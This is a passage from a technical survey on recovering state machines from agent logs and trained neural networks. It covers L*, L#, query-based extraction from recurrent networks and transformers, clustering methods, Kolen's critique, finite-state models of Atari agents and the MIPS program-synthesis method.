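The directly-follows machine describes the whole system of model, harness, tools and user, and it omits much of what the model responds to. For example, a model might follow the simple rule of submitting its work when the tests pass and editing it when they fail. If the log records both test results as "text from a tool", the machine shows only that this text is sometimes followed by a submission and sometimes by an edit. To recover the rule, we would have to distinguish the two results and treat them as inputs, with the model's actions as outputs, as in a Moore machine.

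The machine also keeps no record of anything before the last activity, whereas a language model can respond to anything still in its context. Cho and colleagues measured the uncertainty of the next activity, in bits, given the preceding ones. For SWE-agent, it is 2.16 bits with no history, 1.06 with the last activity, 0.80 with the last two and 0.79 with the last three. Knowing the second-last activity removes about a quarter of the uncertainty that remains when only the last one is known. This is partly because half of all activities are user messages, which in this dataset include command output. When the last activity is a user message, the machine has no record of which command the agent ran.

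Remembering the last two or three activities would not be enough for every rule. Suppose an agent submits only if it has run the tests since its last edit, but may search any number of times before submitting. Two internal states, "tested" and "untested", are enough to track this rule, but no fixed number of recent actions would be sufficient. The log contains runs in which the agent edits, tests, searches and then submits, so the directly-follows machine has a transition from Search to Submit. It therefore also allows the agent to edit, search and submit without testing.

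Alergia can recover this kind of memory because it compares what happens after each history. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applied it to an agent that tests the security of computer systems. A language model first sorted the agent's actions and their results into categories, so the symbols retain some of the information that "text from a tool" discards. For each of twelve test systems, Alergia then learned a Markov chain, which is a state machine with a probability for each transition. In one chain, after the agent had found what it needed, it finished the task at once in only 30 per cent of cases and otherwise kept exploring.

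Each system had only 20 runs, however, which is few for Alergia. Suppose the agent in the testing example submits after half of its searches if it has tested, and never if it hasn't. With ε = 0.005, Alergia needs about 48 visits to each of the two search nodes to distinguish them. If all 20 runs passed through both nodes, the submission frequencies at the two nodes would have to differ by 77 percentage points. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues may have used a different setting, but with any reasonable one Alergia would miss moderate differences in so few runs.

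Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested the chains by using them to guide weaker language models. One small model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts without help, and in 23 of 60 when a program tracked its progress through the chain and suggested one action at a time. The chains therefore contained useful information, but the suggestions also drew on commands that had worked for a stronger model. The researchers did not test whether a machine that stores only the last action would have helped as much.

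*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) groups the steps of a run into states, fits a Markov chain and tests whether adding the second-last state improves the chain's predictions enough to justify the extra parameters. It also tests whether the chain predicts the right distribution of times to success. On 15 simulated datasets in which the next state depended on the last two, the first test rejected every chain and the second rejected none, so a chain can predict how long an agent will take while missing how its next state depends on earlier ones.

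Tran-Truong and Le have not yet applied this test to real runs, but Cho and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for SWE-agent. The test compares the improvement in fit, measured as twice the gain in log-likelihood, with twice the number of extra parameters. The dataset contains about 111,000 steps, and knowing the second-last activity reduces uncertainty about the next one by 0.26 bits per step, which gives an improvement of about 40,000. Even if every pair of activities had its own probabilities, twice the number of extra parameters would be only about 25,000. SWE-agent's directly-follows machine would therefore fail the memory test, despite its replay fitness of 0.999.

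## Extracting automata from sequence models by asking queries

An agent's log has gaps because nobody chose its inputs to fill them, but anyone with a copy of a trained network can run it on any string and then reset it. Four two-state DFAs fitted the log of a's in the second section, and labels for the strings b and ab would have ruled out all but one. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, chooses such strings.

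### A run of L*

L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the system accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a complete candidate DFA accepts the same strings as the system and, if not, returns a counterexample, a string on which the two disagree.

Suppose the system accepts the strings over {a, b} with an odd number of a's. L* records the answers in an observation table, with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. An entry is 1 if the system accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise. At first the only prefix and suffix are the empty string, ε. The lower part of the table lists each prefix extended by one symbol, here a and b.

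The first three queries give 0 for ε, 1 for a and 0 for b. A table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. This one is not, because the row for a is 1 and the upper part contains only a 0. L* therefore moves a to the upper part and queries its extensions, aa and ab:

| Part | String | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | 0 |
| Upper | a | 1 |
| Lower | b | 0 |
| Lower | aa | 0 |
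| Lower | ab | 1 |

The table is now closed, and each distinct row in the upper part becomes a state. The row for b equals the row for ε, so b leads from the start state back to itself. Likewise, aa leads back to the start state, and ab stays in the accepting state. After five membership queries, L* proposes this DFA, which is correct.

If two prefixes have different rows, some suffix is accepted after one and rejected after the other, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem they belong to different states, but prefixes with equal rows may still differ on a suffix that is not in the table. This can't happen with a two-state language, but it does with the three-state machine from the second section, where b leads from the accepting state to a third state that accepts everything. L* receives the same five answers and proposes the same two-state DFA. This time the reply is a counterexample, such as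 aba, which the system accepts and the DFA rejects.

L* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the upper part. The strings a and ab now have equal rows, but after one more a they do not, since the system rejects aa and accepts aba. Such a table is inconsistent, and L* repairs it by adding the suffix that reveals the difference, in this case a:

| Prefix | ε | a |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 |
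| a | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 1 |
| aba | 1 | 1 |

The three distinct rows give three states, and the second hypothesis is correct. The whole run uses labels for 14 strings.

### The number of queries

Each counterexample produces at least one new distinct row, and there can be no more distinct rows than states in the smallest DFA for the language. If that DFA has n states, L* needs at most n equivalence queries. With k symbols and counterexamples of at most m symbols, the upper part grows to at most n + m(n − 1) prefixes and the table to at most n suffixes. The number of membership queries is therefore at most

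(k + 1) × (n + m(n − 1)) × n.

For ten states, two symbols and counterexamples of 100 symbols, this is 27,300.

L#, a newer algorithm by Vaandrager and colleagues, stores the answers to its queries in a prefix tree and keeps a list of prefixes that it has proved lead to different states. When a one-symbol extension of a listed prefix could still match several of these candidate states, L# queries the extension followed by a suffix that separates two of them, and the answer rules out at least one. If no candidate is left, the extension leads to a new state. Once every extension has exactly one candidate, L# proposes a hypothesis.

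Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, used a proof assistant to verify that L# needs at most

(k + 1) × n × (n + 1) + (n + 1) × ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

queries of both kinds together, for Mealy machines. With the numbers above, that is 408. Most of the saving comes from a binary search for the informative part of each counterexample, so that its length enters only as a logarithm. Rivest and Schapire had introduced this search decades earlier, and it also works with L*.

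Both bounds depend on receiving counterexamples. Wissmann also verified that if the reply to a wrong hypothesis is only "no", no algorithm can learn every DFA with a number of queries polynomial in its size. The proof uses essentially the combination lock from the first section. Each query may eliminate only one code, but a counterexample to the hypothesis "always closed" contains the right code.

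### Searching the hidden states for counterexamples

We can answer a membership query by running the network on the string. We can't answer an equivalence query this way, because we would have to compare the network with the hypothesis DFA on infinitely many strings. For recurrent networks in general, equivalence with a DFA is undecidable. We could test random strings instead, but if the hypothesis is nearly right, finding a disagreement may take a very long time.

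*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses the network's hidden states to direct the search. It divides the space of hidden states into cells and treats each cell as one state of a second automaton, alongside L*'s hypothesis. The first hidden state found in a cell determines the cell's label and transitions. Both automata approximate the same network, so if they disagree on a string, running the network on that string shows which one is wrong about it.

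Suppose a network has learned the three-state language above, and L* has proposed the two-state DFA. The program starts with a single cell and follows both automata in parallel. It finds that ε and a lie in the same cell but lead to different states of the hypothesis, so it looks for a suffix that separates these two states. The empty suffix does, so the program runs the network on ε and a. If the network contradicted the hypothesis on either string, that string would be a counterexample. But the network rejects ε and accepts a, as the hypothesis predicts, so the cell was too coarse and the program splits it.

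A split usually adds only one cell. The program fits a support vector machine to separate one hidden state from the others in its cell. This classifier places a boundary between two groups of points with as wide a margin as possible.

If the partition stays too coarse, the method can accept a wrong hypothesis. Suppose the hidden states for a and ab share a cell after the first split. The hypothesis also assigns both strings to one state, so the program finds no conflict. It continues from only one hidden state per cell, so it never tries aba and accepts the two-state DFA. To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues made the first split much finer than the later ones. It cuts the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most, creating up to 1,024 cells. If a and ab then fall into different cells, the program continues from both and finds that the network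 accepts aba.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine, so each state of the extracted DFA corresponds to a real difference in the network's behaviour. The extracted DFA therefore never has more states than the smallest DFA that accepts the network's language, but it may have fewer. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the two automata does not prove that either is equivalent to the network.

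### Results from 2018

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, the two most common types of recurrent network at the time. They trained one GRU on each of the seven Tomita languages and recovered the correct DFA from each network in under two seconds.

They then trained 54 networks on random languages whose smallest DFAs had five or ten states, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. In 36 cases, the method recovered the exact DFA of the training language. Most of the other extractions ran out of time, but their last hypotheses usually agreed with the networks on more than 99 per cent of test strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. In one case, the method accepted a two-state DFA that poorly matched a network trained on a five-state language. The fine first split should prevent this failure.

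An older method, which divides every dimension of the hidden space into equal intervals in advance, did not finish on the ten-state languages within 1,000 seconds. Its incomplete automata often had over 60,000 states.

The most interesting results came from networks that seemed to have learned their task perfectly. One was an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses, with 100 per cent accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, and several similar strings. Random sampling found no further counterexample in 400 seconds. The network's behaviour was so irregular that the extraction failed. The extracted DFA reached 134 states, but its accuracy on the training set was close to chance.

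Another LSTM learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It too had perfect test accuracy. L* proposed the correct DFA for this language after 9.5 seconds, and a researcher who expected that answer might have stopped there. After another 85 seconds, however, the method found that the network wrongly accepted "aca11". The final DFA had 118 states and agreed with the network on at least 99.9 per cent of sampled strings, so it described the network accurately, whereas the first DFA described only the task.

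The test sets missed these errors because they contained few relevant strings. L* builds a DFA that fits everything seen so far, and the search then concentrates on strings that the network might classify differently.

### When no small automaton exists

Weiss and colleagues also trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced parentheses with letters in between. Like the bracket strings in the first section, these strings do not form a regular language. The early hypotheses each accepted balanced strings up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. In 400 seconds both extractions reached depth 8, compared with 2 and 3 when random sampling supplied the counterexamples. Random strings over 28 symbols rarely contain deeply nested balanced parentheses.

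This process never ends for a language that is not regular. Wissmann compares it to guessing a number when the reply is always "too low". After any finite number of guesses, the replies are still consistent with some very large number. Similarly, the extraction from the parentheses networks can't distinguish a network that counts without limit from one that fails at depth 1,000.

A network on a computer has finitely many hidden states. The GRU in this experiment had a hidden state of 100 numbers, which at 32 bits each can take at most 2^3,200 combinations, so its language is, strictly speaking, regular. But a DFA with that many states is useless, so the practical question is whether a small one fits.

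An unfinished extraction can still be informative. The last hypotheses agreed with the parentheses networks on 99.98 per cent of the training strings, and a reader who sees the depth increase from one hypothesis to the next can guess the general rule, which no DFA can express. The guess would need further testing, because late in the run on the GRU, the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, which showed that this network had not learned the rule.

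### Simpler partitions and richer inputs

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replaced the support vector machine with a simpler calculation. When two hidden states h₁ and h₂ in one cell conflict, the program divides the cell by the flat surface halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. A hidden state x belongs to one side or the other according to the sign of

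(h₂ − h₁) · (x − (h₁ + h₂)/2).

This requires no training. In most of their tests, the last useful change to the partition or the DFA came sooner than with support vector machines.

The experiments used networks with 16 hidden units, 27 regular languages and a ten-second limit on extraction. The extracted DFAs matched 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs with 100 per cent accuracy. One failure was the language in which the fifth symbol from the end is a 1. A DFA for this language needs 2^5 = 32 states to remember the last five symbols, but after ten seconds the DFA for the LSTM had 28 states and was only 68 per cent accurate. Poorly trained networks were not necessarily harder to extract DFAs from. Half of the strings accepted by the LSTM for the fifth Tomita language were not in that language, and a four-state DFA reproduced the network's behaviour, including its errors.

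The test strings had at most 15 symbols, or 10 for languages with three letters, and the search for counterexamples also stopped at about the length of the training strings. Both checks could therefore miss a network that behaves differently on longer strings.

All of these methods assume a small alphabet, because L* tries every symbol in every state. If the inputs are measurements, such as temperatures, there are too many possible values to try. One response is to use register automata, the type of model studied in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025). A register automaton has finitely many states and a few registers, which let it store and compare values. To check that no temperature falls below the first one, for example, it stores the first reading and compares each later reading with it. A DFA would need a different state for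 every possible first reading.

Another response is to group the values. A lattice automaton can label a transition with a range, such as "between 20 and 25 degrees". *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a passive algorithm, which learns such automata from a fixed set of the network's runs and so needs no equivalence queries.

Adriaensen and Maene's *Extracting Moore machines from transformers using queries and counterexamples* also applies queries to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. L* needs no change, since it uses only the outputs. But a transformer can look back at all earlier symbols and does not compress them into one hidden state, so the search through cells cannot be applied directly. An extracted machine describes only the transformer's outputs, so it does not show whether the transformer computes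 them step by step.

Language models that choose their outputs at random can also give inconsistent answers. L* treats every answer as exact, so these inconsistencies can lead it to add states, as wrong labels did with the exact solver.

### What a passed test guarantees

Without a perfect answer to equivalence queries, the researcher has to test the hypothesis on a finite set of strings. Engineers call this conformance testing. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing it.

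The Wp method is guaranteed to find any difference between the system and the hypothesis if the system has at most k more states than the hypothesis. It brings the system to each state of the hypothesis, applies every sequence of k inputs, and then applies further inputs to check that the system has reached the expected state. The number of tests grows exponentially with k. With a ten-state hypothesis and two inputs, allowing for ten extra states takes about 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 tests, and allowing for twenty takes over ten million. For a trained network, nobody knows a useful value of k in advance.

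Testing a hypothesis on random strings gives a statistical guarantee that does not depend on the number of states. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of strings passes N random tests with probability below e^(−εN), by the same calculation as for missed transitions in the previous section. After 3,000 tests without a disagreement, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. L* tests several hypotheses, which gives wrong ones more chances to pass, so each hypothesis has to be tested on more strings than the last. For the same confidence and error rate, Angluin's scheme would use about 3,700 strings for the first hypothesis, and about 700 more for each hypothesis after that than for the one before.

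This guarantee applies only to strings drawn in the same way as the test strings. For the combination lock, "always closed" will almost certainly pass 3,000 tests with random twenty-digit codes. Its error rate is below 0.1 per cent, but it is wrong about the one code that opens the lock.

The third method, RandomWp, visits a state of the hypothesis, takes a random walk from there, and then checks the state it has reached. It lacks the guarantee of Wp but often finds differences with few tests.

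Kruger and colleagues measured how often weak tests lead to wrong models, using network protocols rather than neural networks. They applied L# to 596 implementations of TLS, a protocol that secures web connections. The correct models had only 6 to 14 states. With about 2.6 million interactions, L# returned a wrong model for 75.9 per cent of the implementations. More thorough tests raised the number of interactions to 14.3 million, and 32.6 per cent of the models were still wrong. L# always finds the correct model when equivalence queries are perfect, so these errors came from the tests.

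### Active, passive and gradient-based learning compared

*Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) compared how much data different methods need to learn the same machines. The machines were controllers from a competition for software that builds controllers from specifications. They included lift controllers, timers and arbiters, which decide whose request to grant. L* could query each controller directly, with random walks in place of equivalence queries. RPNI, the state-merging algorithm from the previous section, received between 5,000 and 30,000 random runs of 20 steps. These runs recorded both inputs and outputs, so in this case RPNI had the negative information it needs.

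The third learner was a state-space model, a recurrent network whose next hidden state is a linear function of the current one and the input. Fishell and colleagues trained it by gradient descent on 9,000 runs. L* learned 77.3 per cent of the controllers perfectly, RPNI 56.0 per cent and the state-space model 33.3 per cent. Five of the tasks show how much the results varied:

| Task | L*: queries and accuracy | RPNI: runs and accuracy | State-space model: runs processed and accuracy |
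|---|---|---|---|
| abcg_arbiter | 921, 100% | 5,000, 100% | 3,600,000, 100% |
| collector_v2 | 4,345, 100% | 30,000, 6.5% | 8,100,000, 100% |
| lift | 1,976, 100% | 5,000, 100% | 8,100,000, 0.1% |
| box-real | 291,353, 100% | 5,000, 100% | 8,100,000, 30.3% |
| evasion-real | timed out | 5,000, 100% | 8,100,000, 82.3% |

Fishell and colleagues conclude that state-space models need orders of magnitude more data than the other two methods. But the last column counts the same 9,000 runs again each time the training program processes them, so its large numbers measure computation. The state-space model used about as many distinct runs as RPNI. RPNI might have needed fewer runs than reported, since 5,000 was the smallest number tested. The accuracy scores are not fully comparable either. The state-space model was scored on whether it predicted every output in a run correctly, while the other two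 methods were scored on the share of runs generated by the learned machine that the original accepted.

On collector_v2, L* succeeded with a few thousand chosen inputs, whereas RPNI was still almost entirely wrong after 30,000 random runs. More data did not always help RPNI. On one kitchen timer, its accuracy fell from 28.6 per cent with 15,000 runs to 13.9 per cent with 20,000, then rose to 93.5 per cent with 30,000. Like evidence-driven state merging, RPNI cannot undo a bad merge.

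On box-real, however, L* needed almost 60 times as many queries as RPNI needed runs, and on evasion-real it did not finish. L* has to try every input in every state, including those a typical run never uses, and a controller with ten on/off inputs has 1,024 possible inputs at each step. A few of the machines L* returned were also slightly wrong, because the random walks missed the remaining counterexamples.

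## Reading programs out of the hidden states of trained networks

L* needs only a network's outputs, although hidden states can guide the search for counterexamples. An older approach extracts the automaton directly from the hidden states. Around 1990, several groups trained small recurrent networks on regular languages and found that the hidden states formed clusters, which they interpreted as automaton states. Barez and colleagues count this work as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

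### Clusters as automaton states

*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes a method that Giles and colleagues introduced in 1992. In one example, a network with four neurons learned to accept only strings without three 0s in a row. Its hidden states on test strings formed clusters when plotted. The clusters tended to be well separated in networks that classified unseen strings well.

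The extraction program divides each neuron's range, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. With N neurons, this divides the hidden space into q^N boxes. Eight neurons and q = 3 give 6,561 boxes, but a trained network often visits only a small fraction of them. The program starts from the network's initial hidden state, feeds in each symbol, and checks which box the new hidden state falls into. A new box becomes a DFA state, and the program continues only from the first hidden state it found there. If the program has visited the box before, it records only the transition. When it finds no new boxes, a standard algorithm merges equivalent states.

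The result depends on q. Suppose the hidden states of a network for the same language differ in only one neuron. Its activation is 0.9 at the start and after every 1, 0.7 after one 0, and 0.55 after two 0s in a row, and it stays at 0.1 once three 0s in a row have occurred. The network accepts if the activation is above 0.5. With q = 2, the three accepting values share a box. Both symbols lead from 0.9 back into that box, so the program stops with a one-state DFA that accepts everything. With q = 3 or q = 4, some of the accepting values still share a box, and the final result is the same. With q = 5, the four values fall into four different boxes, and the DFA is correct.

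Omlin and Giles look for the smallest q whose DFA classifies all the training strings correctly. Several values of q may pass this test and give different DFAs, so choosing the smallest q reflects a preference for simple models, as does searching for the smallest DFA that fits a log. *Rule extraction from recurrent neural networks using a symbolic machine learning algorithm* warns that such shortcuts in the search for clusters may produce rules that do not match the network's behaviour.

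### Memory that fades

Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks with eight neurons each on 1,000 strings from a language whose smallest deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has ten states. The average error was 0.84 per cent on strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.61 per cent on random strings of 100 symbols. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), they attribute this kind of decline in accuracy to unstable internal states, caused by the neurons' smooth response combined with feedback.

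A single neuron that feeds back into itself shows the mechanism. Suppose its activation s changes at each step to

s′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(s − 0.5))).

The neuron has two stable values only if w is greater than 4. With w = 8, the activation settles near 0.98 or 0.02, depending on which side of 0.5 it starts. Small disturbances die out, so the neuron can store a bit indefinitely. With w = 3, a stored 1 falls from 0.98 to 0.81 and then 0.72, and after ten steps it is at 0.52. A stored 0 rises to 0.48 in the same time. The two are easy to tell apart on short strings, but after ten steps a small disturbance can turn one into the other.

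Some trained networks keep their states distinct. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (1994), networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, including strings of up to 1,000 symbols. In Omlin and Giles's experiment, the error was no higher at 1,000 symbols than at 100, so a drift that worsens with every symbol cannot fully explain their networks' mistakes.

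### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that the extracted automata may be illusions. Two hidden states belong to the same automaton state only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs, but clustering shows only that they are close together now. As a counterexample, he built a network with three recurrent units and started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The points first gave different outputs at the seventh step, and after fifty steps they had spread over the whole attractor.

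The same thing happens with a single number between 0 and 1 that we double at each step, dropping the whole part. The output is A if the number is below one half and B otherwise. The outputs from 0.30 and 0.31 agree six times (A, B, A, A, B, B) and differ on the seventh. Every box, however small, contains numbers whose outputs eventually differ, so no finite set of boxes gives a correct DFA. A program that follows one hidden state per box would still return a DFA, but it would be incorrect.

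Kolen also argues that the researcher's choices determine what kind of machine a physical system appears to be. In Kolen's example, a point moves round a circle at a steady speed, and an observer records at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). The record consists of runs of r's, each followed by roughly as many l's. Such runs, collected from points with many different speeds, form a language that no DFA accepts, for the same reason as with matching brackets. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive, a still more complex class, even though the motion has not changed.

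This second argument is weaker against a network trained to accept or reject strings. Training fixes the boundary between the two outputs, so the observer cannot move it, and if the network's language is regular, it has a unique smallest DFA. The boxes are only a means of finding that DFA, and anyone can check them by running the network. The argument from chaos is harder to answer because no choice of boxes would work in a chaotic network.

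One response was to make the network discrete. Kolen discusses a design by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth that replaces the neurons' smooth response with a step function. He objects that the design itself creates the clusters, and that known algorithms already learn regular languages without a network. Das and Mozer built clustering into the training. They assumed that the task requires a finite set of states and that inaccurate weights have moved the network away from one of them. Their system, DOLCE, learns to recover the most likely state.

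Other researchers divide the hidden space differently. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, use an algorithm called CrySSMEx, which builds a state machine from how the network functions, ignoring its layout and weights. The query-based extraction method of Weiss and colleagues likewise splits a region of that space only when the outputs require it.

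Neither response helps if the network has learned something that no small automaton can express. *Representation Beyond Finite States* (Wiles, Blair and Bodén) describes recurrent networks that learned to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages. A network could count opening brackets, for instance, by halving an activation at each one and doubling it at each closing bracket. The successive values 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 get closer together as they approach zero, so any fixed grid eventually puts different counts in the same box.

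Kolen accepted extraction for one purpose, finding an automaton. If an engineer trains a network only for this and then discards the network, it does not matter whether it really worked like that automaton.

### Moore machines from game-playing agents

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) applied the idea to agents that play Atari video games. The agents see images, which are far too varied to serve as an alphabet, so the method has to make both the observations and the hidden states discrete.

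They did this with autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In their version, called a quantised bottleneck network, each middle unit can only output −1, 0 or 1. Before rounding, the unit applies the function 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which has slope zero at x = 0 and so makes 0 easier to produce. One autoencoder learned to compress the agent's hidden states and another its image features.

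Koul and colleagues then inserted the two autoencoders into the agent, so that every observation and hidden state passed through a discrete code. Small reconstruction errors can change the agent's behaviour, so they fine-tuned the combined network to match the original's action probabilities. They then ran the network and recorded all the codes that occurred and the transitions between them. This gives a Moore machine whose outputs are the agent's actions. They minimised the machine with a standard algorithm and merged observations that always had the same effect.

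On tasks with a known answer, the method usually recovered it. For the language of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, a bottleneck of 16 units produced 316 codes, which minimisation reduced to the correct four states. With 8 units, the machine was only 96 per cent accurate and still had 115 states after minimisation, so a code that is too coarse can make the machine larger.

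For each Atari game, they tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes:

| Game | Score of original agent | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning | States before minimisation | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
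| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The discrete agent never pressed it and ran out of time. This moment is rare in the recorded games, so the autoencoders reconstructed it poorly.

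The minimal machines suggested how each agent used its memory. The Pong machine has one state per action, and each observation leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the agent appeared to need no memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines each have only one observation, which means the agents ignored the screen. The Freeway agent always moved up, and the Bowling agent played a fixed opening followed by a repeating loop. The other three agents seemed to use both memory and observations.

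### What minimisation hid

Two of the same researchers, Koul and Fern, later revised these conclusions with Danesh and other colleagues. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh et al., 2021), they found that minimisation merges states that play different roles in the game, so they studied the machines before minimisation. They looked for decision points, states where the next state depends on what the agent sees.

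Suppose an agent repeats the actions up, up, down, and the screen always shows frames 1, 2 and 3 in step with them. The unminimised machine is a loop of three states with no decisions. The two "up" states never receive the same frame, so the algorithm can merge them without contradicting the record. After the merge, the next action depends on the frame: frame 2 leads to "up" again and frame 3 leads to "down". The minimised machine therefore makes an agent that replays a fixed sequence from memory look like one that has no memory and reacts to the screen.

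Danesh and colleagues used versions of the games without randomness, so the same ambiguity could arise. They also tested whether each decision mattered. A program removed one branch at a time, sent the machine down the most common remaining branch instead, and restored the removed branch if the score fell too far. These are the numbers of decision points for the smaller of the two codes they tried in each game or control task:

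| Task | Unminimised machine | Minimal machine | After removing unnecessary branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Pong | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Breakout | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Bowling | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 43 | 21 | 0 |
| SeaQuest | 46 | 16 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 30 | 0 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 | 41 | 184 |

Minimisation created all 19 decision points in Boxing. In all seven Atari games, a fixed sequence of actions scored as well as the full machine. With the larger code, the Pong machine did have a decision point, which it reached once per round. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even rounds, and removing the choice did not lower the score.

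This last test shows that the agents did not need the screen in these particular games, but not that the networks ignored it, since the Pong machine did respond to the ball's position. Researchers would have to show a network a frame at an unusual moment to find out how it would respond.

In Lunar Lander, which includes randomness, most decisions mattered. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, two decision points were enough for a perfect score, and they depended mainly on the pole's speed and angle, as one would expect. The approach worked less well for Atari games with randomness, where different runs passed through largely separate sets of states. Danesh and colleagues do not know whether the quantisation failed or the networks really store many fixed action patterns.

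### MIPS: from hidden states to Python code

A table of a thousand states is hard to read even if it is correct. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presents MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method that turns a recurrent network into a short Python program. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task with perfect test accuracy, because a small network is more likely to contain a simple algorithm.

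The weights of that network still look random, since many different weights produce the same behaviour. If the hidden state h changes by h → Wh + Vx + b for input x, we can replace h with Ah for any invertible matrix A, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. MIPS uses this freedom to simplify the network in five steps:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whitening | Rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, which makes the next step more accurate |
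| Jordan normal form | Chooses coordinates in which the hidden variables affect each other as little as possible |
| Toeplitz transformation | Uses the freedom that remains to simplify how the input enters |
| De-biasing | Removes unnecessary constants |
| Quantisation | Rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number |

Without these steps, the program for a network that adds up the last five numbers has lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190". With them, the program has five variables that each pass their value to the next, and it outputs their sum.

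MIPS then looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. For example, a hidden variable might take the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the variable encodes these integers. In several dimensions, the points form a slanted grid, or lattice, and a generalised version of this calculation recovers the integers. Some grid points may be missing, because not every combination of integers occurs in training.

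If the hidden states instead form 2, 4 or 8 clusters, MIPS treats each cluster as a combination of one, two or three bits. It tries every way of assigning the bit combinations to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 4! = 24 ways for four clusters and 8! = 40,320 for eight, but about 21 trillion for sixteen.

After this step, the network is a lookup table from old values and inputs to new values, and MIPS uses symbolic regression to search for short formulas that reproduce the table. For bits, it can always write the function as an "or" of "and" clauses, and it checks whether the output depends only on how many inputs are 1. For integers, it tries a linear formula first and then a brute-force search over combinations of simple operations.

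### Binary addition in four clusters

One of the networks learned to add two binary numbers, reading a digit from each at every step. Its hidden states, about 10,000 points, form four tight clusters. MIPS interprets these as the four combinations of two bits, the output digit and the carry for the next step. The hidden state has to contain the output digit as well as the carry because the network's output depends only on the hidden state, as in a Moore machine.

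Four clusters and four possible pairs of digits give a table with 16 rows. MIPS reduced it to two formulas. The new output bit is the exclusive-or of the old carry and the two digits, so it is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The new carry is 1 if at least two of the three are 1. Adding 3 and 3, with the lowest digit first, goes as follows:

| Step | Digits | Old carry | Output bit | New carry |
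|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs, lowest digit first, are 0, 1, 1, which is binary 110, or 6. Counting the start, where both bits are 0, the hidden state passes through all four clusters during this sum. The program uses the add-and-carry method that children learn at school, and engineers call the corresponding circuit a ripple-carry adder. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool, Dafny, to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

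### Results and failures of MIPS

MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks on bits and integers. The researchers had removed from the benchmark any task that a recurrent network did not learn perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, as of January 2024, solved 30 of the tasks and failed on 13 that MIPS solved. However, GPT-4 Turbo received only short example lists of ten elements and had three attempts, whereas the networks trained on a very large number of examples. The comparison is also weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable.

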